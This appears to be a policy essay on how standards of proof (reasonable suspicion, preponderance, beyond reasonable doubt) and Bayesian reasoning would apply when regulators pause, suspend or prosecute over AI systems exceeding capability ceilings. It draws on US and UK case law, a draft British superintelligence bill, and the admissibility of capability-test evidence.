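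English courts call the ordinary civil standard the balance of probabilities and have no standard between it and the criminal one, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Re B* (2008). British statutes also let officials act on reasonable suspicion or reasonable belief, and belief is the more demanding of the two.

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (Judicature, 2016) reports a survey in which 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, translated these phrases into percentages. The table also includes a 1982 survey of 195 federal judges, described in the same article, and results for lay people from *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains* (Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues, 2025).

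| Standard | Judges, 2007–2012 | Standard deviation between judges | Federal judges, 1982 | Lay people, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 42% | 22.5 points | 31% | – |
| Probable cause | 50% | 16.6 points | 46% | – |
| Preponderance | 54% | 5.4 points | 56% | 61% |
| Clear and convincing | 73% | 10.6 points | – | – |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90% | 7.0 points | 90% | 83% |

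Hartsough and colleagues inferred the threshold from people's decisions instead of asking them for a percentage. Each of 5,468 participants read one short scenario with evidence of a stated strength and made a yes-or-no decision. The threshold is the strength at which half said yes. A jury that behaved like these participants would tend to convict at an 85% probability of breach, but the average judge in the surveys would not.

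Judges differ most about reasonable suspicion, the standard that an AI regulator would probably use most often. They could therefore disagree about whether the same test result justifies an inspection.

### Objections to using numbers at all

Many judges refuse to attach percentages to the standards. The Supreme Court held in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) that probable cause can't be quantified because it depends on all the circumstances. In a 2004 case that Judicature describes, a robbery victim rated her certainty about a suspect at "seven or eight" out of ten. A District of Columbia appeals court overturned the finding of guilt, partly because an older survey showed that judges required more certainty than that. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold".

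Philosophers have a deeper objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* calls the puzzle of naked statistical evidence. In a well-known version, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, yet few people think the organisers should win a lawsuit against any one of them on that figure alone. Similarly, suppose 60% of models trained with a certain amount of computing power exceed a ceiling. A regulator could then show that a model more likely than not exceeds the ceiling by proving only how much computing power was used to train it, without testing the model.

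Claims with several parts cause another difficulty. Suppose a law covers only systems that outperform people in mathematics, programming and persuasion. If a system is 70% likely to meet each condition, and the three are independent, it is 34% likely to meet them all. A court that checked each condition separately against a 50% standard would find a breach that probably hadn't happened.

These are good reasons not to give jurors a percentage and to require evidence about the particular system, but they are weaker reasons for a regulator to avoid numbers. A rule that 26 passes out of 40 prove a breach already implies a probability, and calculating that probability lets other people judge whether the rule is reasonable.

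### Who bears the risk of a mistake

In *In re Winship*, a New York judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a pocketbook. The judge acknowledged that the proof might not establish guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but state law required only a preponderance of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the finding.

Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurrence explains that courts will sometimes get the facts wrong, and that the standard of proof affects how often each kind of error occurs. A preponderance standard in criminal trials would free fewer guilty people but convict many more innocent ones. Harlan concluded that the standard should reflect how harmful each error is, which is also the basis of the expected-cost rule. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, that rule gives a threshold of 91%, close to the judges' average.

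The U.S. Supreme Court's *Addington v. Texas* (1979) applied this reasoning to a man whose mother had asked the state to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Court found a preponderance too little, because he had far more to lose from a mistake than the state did. But it did not require the criminal standard, because commitment wasn't a punishment and doctors and relatives would have continuing opportunities to notice and correct an error.

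The Court also doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. It thought that standard worked for "specific, knowable facts", but psychiatric diagnosis depends heavily on interpretation. An AI's success rate on a defined class of tasks is fairly close to a knowable fact, but whether the AI could disempower humanity is much more like a prediction of dangerousness. A prosecutor might therefore never be able to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it could.

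### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability of breach

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is the method's success rate over many repetitions, not the probability that this system exceeds the ceiling. An interval entirely above the ceiling therefore does not by itself meet the criminal standard. *confidence intervals if only it were* (2019) quotes the 2011 edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for American judges, which makes the same point about confidence levels in general.

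The 40-task test shows how large the difference can be. If a system passes 26 or more tasks, the one-sided 95% interval for its true success rate lies above the 50% ceiling. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 900 are exactly at the ceiling and 100 have a true success rate of 60%.

1. A system at the ceiling gets 26 or more passes 4.0% of the time, so about 36 lawful systems do so.
2. A system at 60% does so 31.7% of the time, so about 32 unlawful systems do.
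3. Of the 68 systems with such a score, 32 are unlawful, or 47%.

The regulator could truthfully report 95% confidence for every one of these 68 systems, even though more than half of them are lawful. The share that are unlawful could be far higher with a different mix of systems, so it can't be calculated from the test alone.

Courts often misinterpret confidence intervals. According to Schachtman Law's *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals*, the manual's statistics chapter now identifies several frequently cited decisions that define them incorrectly. It also warns against a second mistake, which is to think that 95% of repeated studies would give results inside the original study's 95% interval. For two large tests of equal size, the chance that the second result falls inside the first test's interval averages about 83%, because the second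 result has its own random error.

### From a 10% prior to a 36% posterior

Suppose the prior probability of a breach is 10% and the result is five times as likely if the system exceeds the ceiling as if it doesn't.

1. A 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9.
2. Multiplying by five gives odds of 5 to 9.
3. The posterior probability is 5/(5 + 9), or 36%.

If lawful systems have a true pass rate of 40% and unlawful ones 60%, as in earlier examples, 22 passes out of 40 are evidence of about this strength. The result makes a breach more than three times as probable as before, but the system is still probably lawful. This evidence is too weak for any civil or criminal finding, but it is enough for a precautionary pause if a short pause does much less harm than a missed breach.

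It is less clear whether 36% amounts to reasonable suspicion, because it is above the judges' average in 1982 but below the average in the later survey. A legislature that wants to let officials act on such evidence should therefore specify what score is enough.

The next table uses the later survey's averages to show how many passes each standard would require.

| Standard | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
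|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion (42%) | 26 | 23 | 20 |
| Preponderance (54%) | 26 | 23 | 21 |
| Clear and convincing (73%) | 27 | 24 | 22 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt (90%) | 29 | 26 | 23 |

The prior matters as much as the standard of proof. Twenty-three passes prove a breach beyond a reasonable doubt if the prior is 50%, but don't even establish reasonable suspicion if it is 1%.

The calculation also depends on how capable lawful systems are. If they were typically at 50% instead of 40%, a lawful system would be about as likely to get 22 passes as a system at 60%. The result would then not be evidence either way, and the probability of a breach would stay at 10%.

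### Who may set the prior

Criminal courts have resisted letting experts choose a prior. In *State v. Skipper* (1994), a sexual assault case, an expert testified that the defendant was 99.97% likely to be the father of a child, a figure calculated from a 50% prior. Connecticut's Supreme Court held that this conflicted with the presumption of innocence. In *R v Adams* (1996), a defence expert showed an English jury how to apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining a prior with new evidence. The Court of Appeal objected that this intruded on the jury's task and would confuse the jurors.

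An expert at a criminal trial should probably report only the strength of the evidence, for example that the result is five times as likely from an unlawful system as from a lawful one. The jury would then combine this with the other evidence, which keeps the expert out of the jury's role. But jurors may still mistake "five times as likely" for an 83% chance of guilt, which would be right only if the chance was 50% before they considered the result.

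When an agency decides whether to approve a product, it can set a prior openly. The obvious basis for it is the share of comparable systems that turned out to exceed the ceiling, but "comparable" could mean all AI systems, the year's most advanced ones or the developer's own earlier models. With evidence that multiplies the odds by five, a prior of 1% gives a posterior of 5%, while a prior of 50% gives 83%. An agency could reach almost any result if it chose the comparison group after seeing the score.

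The agency would do better to publish the prior and its basis before testing, let developers challenge it, and report the posterior for a range of priors. If the verdict is the same across the range, the dispute over the prior doesn't need to be settled. With 29 passes, for instance, the probability of a breach exceeds 90% for every prior in the table. If the verdict depends on the prior, the agency should collect more evidence.

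### Inspection, suspension and conviction in the British draft

The draft Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill from ControlAI sets a different requirement for each step. "The minister" here is the Home Secretary.

| Step | What the authorities must establish | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection (clause 25) | reasonable grounds to suspect certain offences; no suspicion needed if monitoring duties apply | no entry to private homes |
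| Suspension notice (clause 26) | the minister's reasonable belief in an actual or likely breach of the rules, and in a material risk of contributing to superintelligence | the period in the notice, with no maximum |
| Emergency direction (clause 29) | the minister's reasonable belief that a listed skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary | six months, renewable |
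| Conviction | proof beyond reasonable doubt, under general criminal law | up to life in prison for the main offences |

The requirements for suspension notices and emergency directions are lower than "reasonable belief" suggests, because part of what the minister must believe is only that a risk exists. Most people would call a 36% chance that a system is dangerous a material risk, so the minister could be almost certain that the risk exists while thinking the system is probably safe. An emergency direction doesn't require a breach of the law, and it can cover a skill that is only "approaching" a dangerous level.

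Suspension notices can stop the same activities as emergency directions but have fewer safeguards. Before giving a direction, the minister must consider whether a less restrictive measure would be adequate and how the direction would affect lawful work. A notice requires neither step and can last indefinitely, while a direction is limited to six months. The main extra condition for a notice is a reasonable belief that there is a breach or is likely to be one. A minister could therefore use a notice to avoid the six-month limit, so Parliament should apply the same limits to both.

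Anyone who ignores either order without a reasonable excuse could face two years in prison. The prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person disobeyed the order, but would not have to prove that the AI was dangerous.

### Should a reversible measure need less proof?

The case for a low standard is that a pause prevents harm while testers collect the evidence that could justify lifting the pause. If the minister had to wait for proof on the balance of probabilities, developers could release dangerous systems while the tests were still running. *Addington* supports part of this argument, since the Court accepted a standard of proof below the criminal one partly because later reviews could correct a mistake.

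The case against a low standard is that it produces many mistaken pauses, and lifting a pause doesn't fully undo the harm. If ministers paused every system with a 36% probability of breach, about two-thirds of the pauses would stop lawful systems. Epoch AI's index of the most advanced models rises by about seven points in six months, so a model could be out of date by the end of a six-month pause. Ministers could also use the threat of a pause to extract concessions. The draft doesn't compensate developers who turn out to have obeyed the law.

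Repeated renewals are a stronger objection. Clause 29 lets the minister renew a direction every six months after reviewing it and giving Parliament reasons, and it sets no overall limit. A stored model doesn't become less capable, so the evidence that justified the first direction could justify every later one. The developer would then face a permanent ban even though nobody had proved to the ordinary civil standard that the model exceeded the ceiling.

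Britain has had this problem with terrorism suspects. From 2005, ministers could impose control orders on reasonable suspicion, restricting where people lived and whom they met. They could renew the orders every 12 months without limit, and at least one person remained under them for more than four years. In 2011, Parliament replaced them with measures that required reasonable belief and normally lasted at most two years. It raised the standard to the balance of probabilities in 2015, then lowered it back to reasonable belief in 2021 and extended the limit to five years.

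A standard of proof that rises over time would allow a quick pause without letting it become permanent by default. For example, the law could require reasonable belief for the first six months, the balance of probabilities for the next six, and something close to clear and convincing evidence after that. The last standard would be new to English civil law, but Parliament could create it. American courts already require clear and convincing evidence to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely, although a person's liberty deserves more protection than a company's product.

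More testing would usually make the higher standards achievable. Suppose testers give 40 new tasks to the system with 22 passes and a 36% probability of breach. That probability rises to 94% if the system passes 24, the number expected of an unlawful system, and falls to 2% if it passes 16, the number expected of a lawful one. A minister who sought a renewal without new tests should therefore have to explain why. The main exception would be when the developer refused to cooperate, since ending the pause would reward the refusal.

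Permanent penalties should require more proof than a pause, even when nobody goes to prison. American law doesn't guarantee this. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court let the Securities and Exchange Commission permanently bar a fund manager from working with investment advisers on a preponderance of the evidence. An agency with the power to dissolve an AI company or destroy its model would probably need to meet only the same standard unless Congress set a higher one. Clear and convincing evidence would be more appropriate, because a court can't restore a model after the authorities destroy every copy.

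### Getting a capability test into court

An American judge may have to decide whether a jury should hear a test result. *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (National Academies, 2025), a chapter of the current *Reference Manual*, explains the rules for federal courts. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, expert testimony must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has reliably applied. If the other side objects, the party offering the testimony must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these conditions.

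In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors for judges to consider, none of them decisive on its own: whether anyone can test the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely scientists accept it.

A capability test's error rates depend on the system's true success rate. If the rule is that 26 passes out of 40 prove a breach, a regulator would have to report at least the risk of a false positive for a system exactly at the ceiling, which is 4.0%, and the chance of missing a system above it. That chance falls from 68% at a true success rate of 60% to about 19% at 70%.

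These figures cover only random error. The regulator should also report how many test items an audit found faulty, how often the test detects the capability in models known to have it, and how much the score changes when testers reword the instructions. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after minor changes to the prompt. They also argue that a retest against the same published limit and inputs can confirm or refute a certificate, which would help satisfy *Daubert*'s first factor.

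According to the *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), ordinary statistical methods usually satisfy much of Rule 702, and disputes are often about how much weight the evidence deserves. An AI developer's best objection would probably be that the test doesn't measure what the law prohibits. An expert might show convincingly that a model passed 90% of a set of programming tasks, but calling it "superintelligent" on that basis would be a much larger step. A 2023 amendment to Rule 702 emphasises that experts must not overstate their conclusions, which should stop a witness from presenting 95% confidence as a 95% probability of breach.

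The regulator could strengthen its position by developing the test before any dispute arises. When the *Daubert* case returned to the appeals court, the judges gave more weight to research that experts had done independently of litigation. Kaye and Stern suggest asking experts which other analyses they considered and what the results were. The regulator could address much of this by publishing its test plan in advance.

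Under the practice directions for English criminal courts, judges should likewise consider whether an expert has taken proper account of a method's margin of uncertainty.

### How far judges defer to the agency

An agency would probably make most decisions under a ceiling, and a court would review them only if the developer challenged them. American agencies generally don't have to follow Rule 702 in their own hearings. A reviewing court treats questions of law and questions of fact differently.

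Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so a court would settle whether "match or exceed" includes a margin. Judges defer to agencies much more on technical findings. After a formal hearing, they usually ask only whether the agency had "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept its conclusion. In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), a nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court held that judges should generally be most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise.

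A reviewing court's deference to officials can matter more than the standard of proof. With 23 passes out of 40, officials who start from a 10% prior will put the probability of a breach at 56%, while those who start from 5% will put it at 37%. Only the first group would find a breach on a preponderance of the evidence, but a court could uphold either decision as reasonable.

Courts' deference to agencies has limits. *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) requires an agency to examine the relevant data and explain its decision, so an agency that ignored known faults in its test items would probably lose. Under *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), defendants have a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks fines for fraud. It is uncertain whether that right would extend to fines for exceeding an AI ceiling.

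The British draft gives developers no right of appeal, so they would have to seek judicial review. The court would mainly ask whether the minister had acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, and wouldn't normally decide for itself whether the AI was dangerous. In *Home Secretary v Rehman* (2001), a deportation case, the House of Lords held that assessing a future danger to national security is a matter of judgment and doesn't require proof of each past act on the balance of probabilities. Ministers would rely on that decision to defend an emergency direction.

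A dispute over salmon fishing shows both the strength of this deference and a way around it. The Environment Agency cut Nigel Mott's catch in the Severn Estuary from several hundred fish a year to about 30, based on contested research into where the salmon came from. In 2016 the Court of Appeal refused to call the agency's science irrational, because judges should be slow to overrule expert bodies on scientific questions. Mott still won in the Supreme Court in 2018, because removing nearly all the value of his fishing right without compensation violated his right to property. A developer could use the same argument against a pause that the minister kept renewing, though national security would weigh more heavily against the developer than fish stocks did against Mott.

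Parliament could reduce the need for such arguments by creating a right of appeal to a tribunal that has technical members and can order a new test. The tribunal would decide for itself whether the evidence met the standard, and it could keep an emergency direction in force until then.
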